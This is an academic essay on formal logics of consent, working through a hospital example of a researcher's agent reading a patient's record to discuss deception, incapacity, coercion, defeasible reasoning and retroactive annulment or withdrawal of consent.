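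Some lies do defeat consent in most people's eyes. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be his twin brother, her boyfriend, the average rating fell to 25.9. Sommers thought people might be asking whether the lie concerned the essence of the act, regardless of how much it mattered to the person deceived. She tested this with 604 respondents. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to be useful, and doesn't much care which part of his body the professor examines. Respondents saw less consent when the professor said he would examine Brett's abdomen and then examined his ears than when he lied about whether the students would learn anything, even though the lie about the body part mattered less to Brett.

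"Essence" is vague, and explaining consent by essence is circular if people identify the essence by asking what the person consented to. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for an independent measure of essence in research on how people describe actions. She considered two linguistic tests. The one based on the word "by" predicted judgements of consent, but the one based on what someone was "basically doing" did not.

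These results suggest that most people would accept Vera's consent despite the lie about the insurer, because Ruben read the record he said he would read. They would probably be less forgiving if he asked for her sleep tests but opened her psychiatric notes. The distinction is similar in the 2025 model. Psychiatric notes are a different resource, so reading them is a different action, which she never authorised. A hidden goal changes neither the action nor its authorisation. The model thus comes close to ordinary intuition here, though not by design, since Apeiron and colleagues also require new consent whenever the goal changes.

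The experiments are less informative about the other cases. Sommers deliberately left out omissions and mistakes, so the results don't show what people would think if Ruben concealed who made the pill or Vera misread his request. Her stories also didn't include software agents that pass on other people's lies.

*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) reports that people's judgements of whether consent is valid depend on whether the giver has the capacities needed for an autonomous decision, not on whether she exercises them. Whether she decided autonomously seems to affect how wrong people think the act is. To reproduce these judgements, a designer would make Ruben's permission depend on Vera's capacity and on the nature of the act, and would record most lies as separate wrongs, as the commitment model already does.

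It doesn't follow that a hospital should build such a system. Sommers says that surveys show what people think, not what is right or what the law should be. She objects that the ordinary view decides for everybody which features of an act are important, when the point of consent is to let each person decide what matters to her. She also worries that victims of fraud may not complain because they believe they have given up their rights. If Vera finds out about the insurer but the hospital's system tells her that the reading was permitted, she may well give up.

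A hospital could instead ask Vera which facts would make her refuse. If she answers "insurers", her authorisation becomes

$$\mathit{Aut}(r,\ v,\ \mathit{study} \wedge \neg\mathit{insurer},\ \mathit{read})$$

where $\mathit{insurer}$ means that an insurer has any part in the study. Ruben then has no permission in the case where an insurer secretly funds real research, whatever most people would regard as the essence of reading a file. The hospital would still have to find out who is paying him, but it could ask his university instead of relying on his word.

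## What happens when the consent giver is incapable or under pressure?

Ruben's lie about the insurer left Vera able to think clearly and free to refuse. Sedation prevents her from thinking clearly, and pressure from the clinic gives her something to lose by refusing. In Sommers's experiments, respondents saw much less consent after blackmail than after a lie, so a model that ignores pressure departs further from ordinary judgement than one that ignores deception.

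### Age, sedation and hard decisions

Singh lists age, mental fitness and attention among the criteria for valid consent, but he doesn't formalise them. They would need different kinds of rule.

Age is a standing status, so a hospital can handle it with a rule about who may hold the role of consenting patient, which Hart called qualification. The date of birth is already on file, and if Vera is fifteen, her tap has no effect. Legal incapacity works the same way. When a court appoints a guardian for a patient, a clerk records this once, and the rule applies until the court changes its order.

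Sedation might begin at nine in the morning and end by late afternoon, so a rule about it has to specify a time. Suppose Vera taps yes at two o'clock, while under sedation, but her phone has no signal and the server receives the message at six, when she is alert. A rule that tests her condition when the message arrives would accept it. The rule should test her condition at the moment of the tap:

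$$\mathit{tap}(v, t) \wedge \neg\,\mathit{sedated}(v, t)$$

If she was alert when she consented on 1 March, her consent still stands when the agent reads the record on 10 March, even though she is under sedation by then, just as the sleeping parent's permission still stands.

Inattention is also temporary, but nurses don't record it on a chart. The server could record that Vera agreed four seconds after opening the request, but that is weak evidence of inattention, because she may have read a leaflet about the study in the waiting room. A slow answer is also weak evidence of attention, since she may have been watching television.

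Capacity can also depend on the decision. Suppose Vera has early dementia. She understands a request to see last year's sleep tests, but not a request to put her genome in a database that will also reveal facts about her brother. A single fact such as $\mathit{alert}(v)$ can't represent this difference. The model needs a relation between a person and a decision, $\mathit{capable}(v, d)$, and some description of what makes one decision harder than another.

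Singh uses the term "consentability" for the power that a system gives its participants over the kinds of consent they can issue. A hospital could use it to let fifteen-year-olds agree to a questionnaire but not to the release of their records. Such a rule covers a class of patients and a class of decisions, but a clinician still has to judge whether Vera can follow this particular request today, and that judgement can't be reused for the next request.

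Some logics exclude incapacity by their axioms. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, develop a logic in which every agent performs exactly one action at every moment. One axiom is

$$\langle i{:}a \rangle \top \rightarrow \mathit{Goal}_i\, \langle i{:}a \rangle \top$$

which means that if agent $i$ does $a$, then $i$ has the goal of doing $a$. It also follows that $i$ believes it is doing $a$. Under sedation, Vera must therefore be doing something knowingly and on purpose. If her tap is the action "agree", she meant to agree. To describe an unintended tap, a designer would have to treat it as an event on her phone and give Vera some other action to intend. Lorini and colleagues restrict themselves to intentional actions deliberately, which makes sense for their subject, but anyone who borrows the logic for consent borrows the restriction as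 well.

### The owner as consent giver

In the 2025 model of Apeiron and colleagues, ownership alone determines who the consent giver is. Vera owns the record even if she is fifteen or sedated, so Ruben's agent always asks her, and the consent becomes Active if she says yes.

A capacity test would stop the agent from accepting consent from someone unable to give it, but the agent would then have nobody else to ask. Suppose Vera is six and her father decides for her. If Vera is the single owner of her record, the agent asks a six-year-old for consent. If her father is the single owner, the agent asks the right person, but he can also do whatever he likes with the record, including selling it. Vera would also need his permission to read it when she is older.

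The designer has to separate owning a record from having authority to decide about it. A second function could take the resource, the action and the time, and return the person who may agree. The record would then remain Vera's, but the father would have a power over Ruben's duty, limited by his own duty to act in her interest.

Ownership of an account also doesn't show who is answering a request for consent. In the hacked account use case, if the hacker sent the message allowing Facebook to delete the account, a system that assumed the sender was the owner would wrongly record that the user had consented.

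### Threats, offers and dependence

Suppose that Ruben is also a doctor at the clinic that will operate on Vera. She could come under pressure in several ways.

- *Threat.* Ruben says that the clinic will cancel her operation unless she agrees.
- *Offer to someone desperate.* Vera is three months behind with her rent, and Ruben offers her €1,000 for access to the record.
- *Dependence.* Ruben asks politely and neither threatens nor offers anything. Vera needs the operation and is afraid to annoy him.

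A threat makes refusing worse for Vera than if Ruben had never asked. An offer gives her another option, which she may feel unable to turn down, but leaves refusing as bad as it already was. When Vera depends on Ruben, the pressure comes from what she thinks he could do, even if he has done nothing to make refusing worse.

To distinguish a threat from an offer, a model must represent what Vera could expect if she didn't agree, and commitments can express part of this. Suppose that $C(k, v, \top, \mathit{operate})$ already holds, where $k$ is the clinic, so the clinic owes her the operation unconditionally. "Agree, or we won't operate" is then a threat to break a commitment. If the clinic owes her nothing and says that it will operate free of charge on patients who share their records, it is offering a new commitment, $C(k, v, \mathit{agree}, \mathit{operate})$. Checking for a broken commitment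 misses some threats. If Ruben threatens to tell Vera's employer that she sleepwalks, and no norm in the system requires him to keep this secret, he would break no commitment by telling.

Singh's ban on coercion covers the threat. His requirement that the receiver not subjugate the giver may cover the dependence, depending on how much inequality amounts to subjugation. He leaves the case of the desperate giver open, though he suggests it could be handled the way judges use discretion where the law is unclear. For the hospital, this might mean asking a committee whether €1,000 is too much to offer a patient who can't pay her rent. The committee could decide sensibly, but a program couldn't work out its decision in advance.

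### What a successful negotiation records

The 2025 model records the outcome of a negotiation but not how the parties reached it, though some traces of pressure can remain in the agreed norms.

| Case | What the agreed norms could include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The clinic will operate if Vera agrees | It already owed her the operation |
| Offer to someone desperate | Ruben will pay Vera €1,000 | She is behind with her rent |
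| Dependence | Nothing unusual | She was afraid of losing the operation |

The threat is the most misleading of these because it looks like a benefit to Vera in the record. If the clinic then operates, it keeps the commitment, which counts towards classifying the consent as Honoured.

Apeiron and colleagues treat threats as a deceptive practice. They worry that someone may threaten an agent with violating a consent when the agent doesn't know that its terms have changed. Requiring an outward act for every change deals with this, but it doesn't help Vera, who knows the terms and what Ruben will do if she rejects them.

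Ruben can also wear her down. If she refuses, his agent can create a new consent instance and ask again the next morning. None of the algorithms limits the number of requests, and agreeing to the twentieth produces the same Active consent as agreeing to the first. If the system keeps the nineteen Deferred instances, an investigator could at least count them.

A better negotiation function would also return what the receiver said would happen if the giver refused. The system could then reject a yes if that consequence would break a commitment to the giver. When the pressure comes from dependence, the receiver makes no such statement, so the hospital would do better to change the procedure. For example, someone not involved in Vera's treatment could make the request, and the hospital could keep her answer from Ruben until after the operation.

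Apeiron and colleagues cite Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre's 2007 work on norm negotiation for the idea that agents can decide for themselves which norms apply to them. This idea can accommodate unequal power, since the stronger party can hold out for better terms. In the 2025 model, however, power can affect only whether the parties agree and on which norms, not whether their agreement is valid.

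### Power over another agent

Lorini and colleagues analyse how one agent comes to have power over another. On their definition, an agent has the power to achieve something only if it has an available action that it would correctly believe to be effective. Someone who knows that treasure is behind one of two doors, but not which one, doesn't have the power to get it, even though he could open the right door by luck.

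Dependence is a relation between one agent's goal and another's action. With $r$ for Ruben, Vera depends on his operating if

$$\mathit{Goal}_v\,X\,\mathit{recover} \;\wedge\; \Box\,(X\,\mathit{recover} \rightarrow \langle r{:}\mathit{operate} \rangle \top)$$

Here $X$ means "in the next state" and $\Box$ means "whatever the agents do". So she wants to recover, and she will recover only if he operates. The formula $[v{:}\mathit{agree}]\bot$ means that Vera does not agree, and $K_r$ that Ruben correctly believes something. One of their theorems, applied to this case, combines dependence with persuasion:

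$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{PersPower}\big(r, v, [v{:}\mathit{agree}]\bot \rightarrow X[r{:}\mathit{operate}]\bot\big) \\
&\wedge\; K_r\,\mathit{Bel}_v\,\Box XX\,\mathit{Dep}(v, r, \mathit{operate}, \mathit{recover}) \\
&\rightarrow\; \mathit{InflPower}(r, v, \mathit{agree})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose Ruben can persuade Vera that he won't operate unless she agrees, and he knows she believes that, two steps from now, her recovery will depend on him. Then he has the power to make her intend to agree. Lorini and colleagues illustrate a corresponding theorem with a country that threatens to attack another to stop it from imposing an embargo.

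The theorem explains the threat well, even if it is a bluff. $\mathit{PersPower}$ concerns what Ruben can get Vera to believe, true or not, so he has the same power over her if he would operate anyway. The theorem is less suited to dependence, because a doctor who doesn't realise that his polite request frightens his patient may have no power over her as $\mathit{PersPower}$ defines it, although she feels the same pressure to agree.

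The theorem predicts that Ruben can get a yes. It doesn't determine whether the yes is valid, and Lorini and colleagues explicitly leave institutional power out of their study. The formula $\mathit{InflPower}(r, v, \mathit{agree})$ describes a power that Ruben has, whether or not he uses it. A rule that made a yes void whenever the formula holds would therefore prevent many honest doctors from ever getting valid consent from their own patients.

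### Influence that leaves a choice

Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, model influence that someone actually exercises. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. One agent eats the apple, and a second agent, who likes apples best and pears least, then takes the banana. The first agent determined the second agent's choice by changing the options, although the second agent still made a choice.

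It is hard to express this in a logic of "seeing to it that". In such a logic, Vera deliberately agrees only if she could have failed to agree. If Ruben sees to it that she agrees, she couldn't have failed to, so he can't see to it that she *deliberately* agrees. Lorini and Sartor solve this by referring to what she would rationally choose:

$$[r\ \mathit{infl}\ v]\,\varphi \;=\; [r\ \mathit{stit}]\,X\,[v\ \mathit{rdstit}]\,\varphi$$

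In words, Ruben sees to it that, at the next moment, Vera will deliberately bring about $\varphi$ if she chooses rationally. "Rationally" means only that her choice fits her own preferences, so influence always leaves refusal possible. Ruben doesn't influence Vera to agree if he seizes her hand and presses her thumb to the screen, but he does if he gets her to agree by threatening to cancel her operation. Lorini and Sartor count her agreement under that threat as voluntary. They follow the philosopher G. E. Moore, for whom a person acts freely if she would have acted otherwise had she so chosen. Vera's coerced agreement meets this condition but fails Singh's requirement of free will.

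Lorini and Sartor also define *strong* influence, which requires that Vera might not have agreed if Ruben had acted differently. If she liked the study and would have agreed anyway, his threat counts as influence but not as strong influence. This requirement is close to the causal test that the rule about lies lacked.

However, strong influence is broader than coercion, since Lorini and Sartor intend the logic to cover rewards and bribes as well as threats. If Vera agrees only because Ruben offers to pay her train fare, he has strongly influenced her, but it would be absurd to reject her consent for that reason. They suggest adding a deontic logic to separate permissible from impermissible influence. That would mark Ruben's threat as forbidden, but Vera's yes would still end his duty, as with the rule against sending requests through the clinic.

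The designer therefore needs to add a condition that the consent giver's yes has no effect if Ruben strongly influenced her to agree by breaching, or threatening to breach, a duty he or the clinic owed her. This rule would void consent given under the threat. It would accept consent given for the €1,000, unless the hospital caps such payments, and consent given after the polite request, since Ruben breaches no duty by asking. Whether it should accept consent in these two cases is again the question about desperation and dependence, which the logic can't answer for the designer.

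### Do software agents need these conditions?

Someone might conclude that a model of consent between software agents can leave out incapacity and pressure, because these agents are never children or under anaesthetic and don't feel fear.

When an agent relays a person's consent, the consent can be defective even if the agent has made no mistake. If Vera taps yes under sedation and her agent passes on "I agree", her consent is as defective as if she had sent it herself. The relay may also hide the defect. A nurse who took Vera's answer by phone might notice her slurred speech, whereas the agent sends the same message whatever state she is in.

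The model of Apeiron and colleagues is meant to include agents that represent people, but its record has only one field for the giver. If that field holds Vera's name, the record doesn't show that an agent answered for her. If it holds the agent's name, the giver isn't the owner of the record. Singh distinguishes *principals*, who are people or organisations, from the software agents that help them. A consent record could keep both names and the time when the principal gave her instruction, so that the hospital can check her condition at that time.

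The case is harder when an agent decides for itself. Suppose that in January Vera tells her agent to accept any request from university sleep researchers. On 1 March, while she is under sedation, the agent accepts Ruben's request. Her sedation doesn't seem to matter, because she made her decision in January, perhaps for occasions like this. But she must have been capable of making it then. If she was confused after an earlier operation when she gave the instruction, every consent the agent has since given under it is defective. That could be hundreds of permissions, even though the agent worked correctly each time.

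An agent's competence also matters, and like a person's, it depends on the decision. A program that handles website cookies well may be a poor judge of a request for Vera's genome. Apeiron and colleagues suggest that an agent's understanding of consent might develop over time, as children's awareness of social norms does, though they say nobody has tried to build this. A hospital could reasonably refuse consent from agents at an early stage of this development, much as it refuses consent from children.

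An agent can give in to a threat without feeling fear. The theorem of Lorini and colleagues refers only to beliefs and goals, which a program can have in the sense the logic requires. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes an experimental prompt that tells a language model to act only for its user's benefit when someone may be making a coercive threat. The model is told to ignore silly threats, such as a protester's warning to a manufacturer that he will stop watering his own houseplants, and always to give in to highly effective ones.

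If Vera's agent followed these instructions and Ruben credibly threatened her operation, it would agree at once. She might want it to, since she needs the operation more than she needs to keep the record private. The agent's calm doesn't make the agreement any freer, because Vera is still the one being threatened. If the agent were told to refuse every request that comes with a threat, the record would be protected but she could lose the operation. The agent could instead agree and report the threat to the hospital at the same time, provided the hospital's system can store the report and has a rule for acting on it.

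## Can a model cancel consent that turns out to be invalid?

Vera taps yes in March and learns about the insurer in June. During those three months, the hospital's system lists Ruben's reading as permitted. The system needs a rule that lets it rely on her yes at first, but drop the conclusion that the reading is permitted if her consent turns out to be invalid.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described rules of this kind in his 1949 essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". An offer, an acceptance and something given in return normally make a contract, but a court may refuse to enforce it if the defendant shows fraud, duress or insanity. Hart concluded that necessary and sufficient conditions can't define a contract, because any list of them has to end with "unless" and a set of defences. He called such concepts "defeasible", a word from property law for an interest that its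 owner keeps unless some event ends it.

Hart used this point against theorists who held that a contract requires full and free consent. He thought they had mistaken a summary of the defences for a further fact about the parties' minds. On his account, calling Vera's yes free means that nobody threatened her, unduly influenced her and so on. Singh's nine criteria are mostly positive requirements, so a system that applied them literally would have to establish her free will before relying on her yes. Hart would treat her yes as valid unless someone objected.

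The essay also claimed that "he did it" is mainly a way of ascribing responsibility and not a description, which was the claim critics attacked most. Peter Geach objected to it in 1960. Someone who says "if Ruben lied, the consent fails" isn't accusing Ruben of anything, but "Ruben lied" seems to mean the same thing there as when someone asserts it. Duarte d’Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Geach's objection is beside the point. Critics were more receptive to the essay's idea of defeasibility. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls the essay perhaps the first clear statement of that idea, and reports that critics uniformly found it the most agreeable part of the paper.

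### Consent as a default rule

Defeasible logic lets a program compute Hart's "unless". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, apply it to counts-as rules. A raised hand, for instance, may not count as a bid if the bidder is also scratching his head. In their business example, a checked invoice counts as ready to send. For special orders, only the finance department may prepare the invoice, so a stronger rule blocks that conclusion if the shipping department prepared it. The company adds this exception without rewriting the general rule.

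A theory in this logic contains indisputable facts and three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a *strict* rule always follows from its premises. A *defeasible* rule, written with $\Rightarrow$, gives a conclusion that contrary evidence can overturn. A *defeater*, written here with $\leadsto$, can only block a conclusion. The theory also states which rules are stronger than others.

To prove a conclusion defeasibly, a program must find a rule that supports it and whose premises it can prove. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, it must also show either that some premise fails or that a stronger rule for the original conclusion applies. Governatori and Rotolo show that a program can work out all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size.

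Vera's consent needs six rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1 &:\ \Rightarrow \mathit{duty} \\
r_2 &:\ \mathit{yes} \Rightarrow \mathit{valid} \\
r_3 &:\ \mathit{valid} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{duty} \\
r_4 &:\ \mathit{deceived} \leadsto \neg\mathit{valid} \\
r_5 &:\ \mathit{incapable} \leadsto \neg\mathit{valid} \\
r_6 &:\ \mathit{coerced} \leadsto \neg\mathit{valid}
\end{aligned}$$

Here *duty* means Ruben's duty to Vera to stay out of her record, and $r_3$ is stronger than $r_1$. So he has the duty by default, a yes normally counts as valid consent, and valid consent ends the duty.

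With no evidence that the consent is invalid, the only relevant fact is *yes*, which supports *valid* by $r_2$. Three defeaters could block this, but the program can't prove the premise of any of them, so it derives *valid*. Then $r_3$ overrides $r_1$, and Ruben may read.

Suppose *deceived* is also a fact. Then $r_4$ applies, and no stronger rule supports *valid*, so the program can't derive *valid*. Rule $r_3$ needs *valid* as a premise, so it no longer applies. Nothing then opposes $r_1$, so Ruben has his duty.

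**Contested evidence.** Vera finds an email in which Ruben promises her record to an insurer. Ruben's university replies with a letter stating that the email concerned another project. The designer adds

$$r_7: \mathit{email} \Rightarrow \mathit{deceived} \qquad\qquad r_8: \mathit{letter} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{deceived}$$

and makes neither rule stronger. The logic is sceptical, so it accepts neither conclusion. Since *deceived* remains unproved, $r_4$ doesn't apply, the consent is valid and Ruben may read, exactly as if Vera had found nothing.

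A hospital may not want to ignore Vera's email completely. It could make $r_7$ stronger than $r_8$, but that would settle the dispute in her favour before anyone had looked into it. Or it could use a weaker notion from the same paper, *support*. A conclusion has support if some chain of rules would lead to it if there were no conflicts. Vera's email supports *deceived* even though the letter prevents a proof, and the hospital could suspend Ruben's access on that basis while it investigates.

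A small change to the rules can change the result. Suppose a designer leaves out *valid*, lets *yes* end the duty directly, and writes the exception as $\mathit{deceived} \leadsto \mathit{duty}$. If Vera proves deception, the defeater stops the program from concluding that the duty has ended. But a defeater can't establish a conclusion, and the *yes* rule still outranks $r_1$, so the program can't conclude that Ruben has the duty either. Software that treats the absence of a provable duty as permission would then let him in.

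### Who has to prove deception?

The six rules treat unproved deception as absent. This is a presumption of validity, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever says the consent was bad. A designer can reverse the burden by replacing $r_2$ and $r_4$ with a single rule that makes honesty a condition:

$$\mathit{yes},\ \neg\mathit{deceived} \Rightarrow \mathit{valid}$$

"Valid unless deceived" and "valid if not deceived" are hard to tell apart in ordinary logic, but in defeasible logic they give different results whenever there isn't enough evidence to establish whether the person was deceived.

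| Evidence about deception | Deception is an exception | Honesty is a condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ruben may read | Ruben may not read |
| Vera's email, with no reply | Ruben may not read | Ruben may not read |
| Vera's email and the university's letter | Ruben may read | Ruben may not read |
| An audit that proves he was honest | Ruben may read | Ruben may read |

*The Syntax of Legal Exceptions*, Kotsoglou's review of Duarte d'Almeida's book on the subject, is subtitled "How the Absence of Proof Is a Proof of Absence Thereof". The hospital has to decide what Ruben may do today, so treating absence of proof as proof of absence is often reasonable for that purpose. As a statement about the past, however, the equivalence is false. The program that derives *valid* from Vera's yes has not established that Ruben told her the truth, and a record that lists her consent as "valid" without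 marking this as a presumption will mislead a later investigator.

The hospital can assign the burden of proof differently for each defect. Ruben knows why he wants the record and Vera doesn't, which is a reason to make him prove his purpose. For sedation, the nurse's chart is better evidence than either party's word. For pressure from the clinic, the hospital could adopt a rule $\mathit{dependent} \Rightarrow \mathit{coerced}$ and so presume coercion whenever the clinic treats the patient. A stronger rule could lift that presumption if someone independent took her answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to show that the person consented.

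A predicate named *deceived* also leaves open who decides that it is true. The logic treats facts as indisputable, so whoever can enter one controls the result. If only Ruben's agent can enter *deceived*, nobody ever will. If Vera can enter it by herself, she can turn any reading she regrets into a breach. The hospital could give the job to a committee through another counts-as rule:

$$\mathit{ruling}(\mathit{committee}, \mathit{deceived}) \Rightarrow \mathit{deceived}$$

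The committee must then decide what the word covers, including whether it covers withheld facts and lies that made no difference, because the program can only apply the committee's decisions.

### From the grant to the ruling

Suppose Vera says yes on 1 March and the agent reads the record on 10 March. She finds the email on 2 June and complains to the committee on 9 June, and the committee rules in her favour on 30 June. The table shows whether Ruben may read the record at each step if the hospital's rules make consent obtained by deception void, and if they make it voidable by the committee. The last column shows the case where the consent was valid and Vera withdraws it on 9 June.

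| Step | Void | Voidable | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, 1 March | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Access, 10 March | Prohibited, so the reading is a breach | Permitted | Permitted |
| Discovery, 2 June | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Challenge, 9 June | Prohibited | Permitted until the committee rules | Prohibited from now on |
| Ruling, 30 June | Prohibited | Prohibited from now on, and perhaps for the past | Prohibited, with no ruling needed |

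The first column gives Ruben's true position, which the system cannot derive in March. As of 10 March, nobody has offered evidence of deception, so the six rules list his reading as permitted in every column.

A second reading on 15 June, after the complaint but before the ruling, would be a breach if the consent was void or Vera had withdrawn it. If the consent was voidable, the reading was permitted when it happened. A cautious hospital would block the file from 9 June in all three cases and record the block as a precaution, not as a finding against Ruben.

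To represent the void case, a system needs two dates for each question, the day it asks about and the day whose information it uses. A question about 10 March should get the answer "permitted" if asked on 10 March and "prohibited" if asked on 30 June. A system that stores only the latest status loses the first answer, which is needed to explain why Ruben's agent got in. The system must also recompute past statuses, because Vera's complaint depends on the second answer.

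The temporal logic in the second part of *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), also by Governatori and Rotolo, attaches both dates to facts and rules. After the ruling, the system can hold

$$\mathit{deceived}^{\,1\,\mathrm{March}}\ @\ 30\,\mathrm{June}$$

which means that in the version of 30 June, Vera was deceived on 1 March. For void consent this late fact is all that changes. The hospital's rules already provided in March that deception blocks consent, so the system only has to run them again with better information. Setting aside voidable consent is different, because Ruben really had a permission and somebody now takes it away.

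### Annulment and abrogation

Lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a norm. *Annulment* removes the norm and all its effects, past effects included (*ex tunc*, "from then"). *Abrogation* usually removes the norm only from now on (*ex nunc*, "from now") and leaves earlier effects standing. Setting aside Vera's consent for the past resembles annulment, and her withdrawal resembles abrogation.

Vera's yes should create its own norm, which both operations can then target. If the hospital instead has one general rule under which any patient's yes permits reading, annulling that rule would cancel everybody's consent. The temporal logic allows separate norms through "meta-rules", whose conclusions are themselves rules, so Vera's yes can bring into force a rule that covers only Ruben and her record.

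It might seem simpler to delete the permission and leave time out of it. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, spend the first part of their work on why this fails. They begin with belief revision, the standard theory of how to remove a statement from a body of beliefs. Suppose the system contains

$$\mathit{yes} \Rightarrow \mathit{mayRead} \qquad\qquad \mathit{mayRead} \Rightarrow \mathit{mayKeepCopy}$$

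Taking only *mayRead* out of the conclusions leaves *mayKeepCopy*, even if Ruben had it only because he could read. Taking out everything that follows from *mayRead* removes too much, since he may have another ground for keeping the copy. Removing a fact can be worse. In their tax example, a man pays the top rate because his income is high. Taking his high income out of the conclusions leaves a rule that everyone pays the top rate, whatever they earn. Deleting Vera's yes in this way could leave a rule that Ruben may read even if nobody has said yes.

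They also try changing the rules directly. Adding a defeater correctly blocks the effects of an annulled norm, but the norm itself stays in the system. Deleting the rule works for annulment but not for abrogation, because it also removes past effects that should survive. Retroactive changes also create the problem of having two versions of the same past, one from before the change and one from after. But in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) later found that, under some restrictions, revising the rules can capture significant aspects of both annulment and abrogation.

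Their own solution keeps every version of the legal system and gives each its own timeline. A retroactive change creates a June version in which March looks different, and leaves the March version unchanged.

The second part works through an example with four rules, and its letters can be given meanings that fit Vera's case. The facts are then that she said yes, that Ruben has a secure server, and that she filled in a questionnaire under a separate consent.

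1. If Vera said yes, Ruben may read her record.
2. If he may read it and has a secure server, he may keep a copy.
3. If he may keep a copy, Vera counts as a participant in the study.
4. If she filled in the questionnaire, she counts as a participant.

In the March version, all three conclusions hold. In June the committee annuls the first rule. Ruben's permissions to read and to keep a copy then both fail, although the second rule is unchanged. Vera still counts as a participant because of the questionnaire.

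To get this result, Governatori and Rotolo give each affected conclusion a marker, such as $\mathit{ann}(\mathit{mayRead})$ for "the permission to read has been annulled". They copy each rule that relied on an annulled conclusion, so that the marker passes along the chain:

$$\mathit{ann}(\mathit{mayRead}),\ \mathit{server} \Rightarrow \mathit{ann}(\mathit{mayKeepCopy})$$

A defeater then blocks any conclusion whose marker holds. The conclusion about Vera's participation survives because the questionnaire supplies a stronger rule against marking it. The markers are necessary because Ruben had good grounds for keeping the copy when the system first derived that conclusion, and without a specific reason to stop, it would carry over into June.

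A designer could also use the markers to create duties. Annulment changes Ruben's legal position but leaves the copy on his server. A rule $\mathit{ann}(\mathit{mayKeepCopy}) \Rightarrow \mathit{mustDelete}$ would require him to delete the copy once his permission to keep it is annulled.

Abrogating a rule may not withdraw the permission it gave. In this logic, a conclusion may be *transient*, holding at one moment, or *persistent*, holding from then on. When someone abrogates a rule, its persistent conclusions can carry over into the new version. If Ruben's permission to read is persistent, he could therefore still have it after Vera abrogates the rule that gave it to him. The designer should make the permission transient, so that Ruben has it each day only if the rule is still in force that day.

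Whether his permission to keep the copy should persist is a policy question. Governatori and Rotolo give an example from welfare law in which some effects of an abrogated rule may persist while others end. In 2006 a person with an income under 5,000 euros counts as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007 the law retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone with an income of 4,000 euros keeps the house but does not remain "needy", since that status would also entitle her to medical aid. A hospital could similarly let published results stand after a withdrawal but bar any new analysis of the data.

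### When a backdated change is allowed

Ruben might object that it is unfair to turn a reading that was permitted in March into a breach in June. King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), model limits of this kind. In their framework a change to the rules happens only if another rule counts some act, such as a vote, as making it. That rule can depend on what the change would do. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, rules out retroactive changes that make criminals of people who were innocent. With *breach* in place of their "criminal", the condition is

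$$\mathit{PaS}\big(P \rightarrow (\mathit{PrV}(\neg\mathit{breach}) \rightarrow \neg\mathit{breach})\big)$$

$\mathit{PaS}$ means "in all past states", $P$ picks out the times before the new version took over, and $\mathit{PrV}$ means "in the previous version". The formula requires that anyone who was not in breach under the old version of the past is not in breach under the new one.

If the hospital first makes deception a ground of invalidity in June and backdates the rule to March, this condition protects Ruben. If the rule existed in March and only the evidence is new, the rules haven't changed, so the condition doesn't apply. If the consent was voidable, the committee already had the power to annul it in March, so Ruben had fair warning. But annulling it retroactively still turns a permitted reading into a breach, and the condition as it stands would forbid that even though he lied.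 The hospital could protect only honest receivers by adding $\neg\mathit{lied}$ beside $\mathit{PrV}(\neg\mathit{breach})$.

Such conditions can allow one part of a change and block another. In one of King and colleagues' cases, based on British tax law, a government tries to remove one tax rule retroactively and bring back an older, harsher one. The removal succeeds because it puts nobody in the wrong, but the reinstatement fails because it would, so the country is left with no tax rule. A hospital runs the same risk if a patient's consent deletes the prohibition on reading instead of overriding it. A ruling could then cancel Ruben's permission for March without restoring the prohibition, and he would have neither.

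Retroactive changes to *powers* have wider effects because they can also undo acts that relied on those powers. King and colleagues imagine a monarch who decrees that all fences must be white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power to make laws, with effect from before the decree, so the decree is invalid too. If a court finds that Vera's guardian never had a valid appointment, every consent he gave for her, and every withdrawal, may be invalid in the same way. A finding that Vera herself lacked capacity throughout March would void both her consent on the 1st and her message on the 20th telling a different researcher to stop.

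A retroactive change can undermine itself. In another case, a parliament votes to retroactively remove the rule that lets it remove rules. If the vote succeeded, the parliament would have had no power to hold it, so in the model the change does not happen. Suppose the committee's power over Vera's consents comes from an enrolment form that she signed under sedation. If the committee annulled the form, it would lose the power to annul anything, including the form. Its authority should therefore come from the hospital's own rules, not from the patient's agreement.

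### Consent records in data protection

Data-protection software mostly supports withdrawal. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, which is the case shown in the last column of the timeline.

In eFLINT, an executable norm language, a designer describes acts by their preconditions and the facts they create or end. A patient's consent can create a fact that links her, the researcher and a purpose. That fact is a precondition for collecting the data, and withdrawing consent ends it. The interpreter processes events one at a time and reports violations.

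When an act's precondition fails in eFLINT, the program reports a violation, but the act still has its effects. If the designer makes being alert a precondition of consenting and Vera says yes while sedated, her yes is reported as a violation but still creates the consent, much as the sister's tap does in the model of Marino and colleagues. To make such consent void, the designer needs a second fact, *valid consent*, which the program derives from the consent only when no defect holds. Ending the consent in June leaves the events of March as they were. But since the specification is executable, an auditor can rerun the events from 1 March with the deception included, and the reading on 10 March will then show up as a violation.

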